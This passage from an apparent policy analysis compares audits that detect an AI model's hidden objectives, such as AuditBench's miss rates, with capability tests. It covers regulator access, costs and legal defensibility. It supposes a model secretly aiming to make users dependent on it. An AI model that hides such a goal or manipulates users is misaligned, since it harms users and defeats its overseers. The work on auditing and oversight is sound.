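| Access | Outputs for the most successful tools so far; weights or activations for the rest | The model without its safeguards; for real-world effects, also volunteers and a laboratory |
| Missed cases | 42 percent with AuditBench's best tool, 78 percent in its hardest group | Unknown, because every result is a lower bound |
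| False alarms | Not measured | Few when testers see the ability used, more when a written test stands in for a real effect |
| Cost | Cheap to run, expensive to confirm | From hundreds to thousands of hours of people's time |

Regulators need more than ordinary customer access to detect a system's objectives or measure its capabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. A regulator that tested Fable in those fields would mostly be measuring the safeguards. The statute must also specify whether its trigger applies to the model, which has the capability, or to the system, which may block its use.

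For now, evaluators can get deeper access only if developers consent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to place evaluators from several organizations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. A regulator enforcing a law would need a legal right to such access, because a developer with something to hide would be the least likely to offer it.

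These experiments differ in cost by several orders of magnitude. One AuditBench run let the agent write up to 25,000 tokens, which would cost $1 even at the $40 per million that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2, excluding the cost of running the target and the tools. A regulator could afford thousands of runs, but people would have to check the agent's guesses. The exercise with Mythos 5.2 took up to 512 hours of participants' time. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 128 people each attended at least 35 four-hour sessions, or about 18,000 hours in total.

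Measuring a model's capabilities is more expensive than detecting its objectives, but the results are easier to defend in court. If testers watched Kestrel's model enter a network, the company's lawyers could argue about whether the network was realistic, but they could repeat the test and would probably see the same result. If auditors instead alleged that the model's objective was to make users dependent on it, the lawyers could answer that its objective was only to be friendly, and every recorded conversation might fit both explanations.
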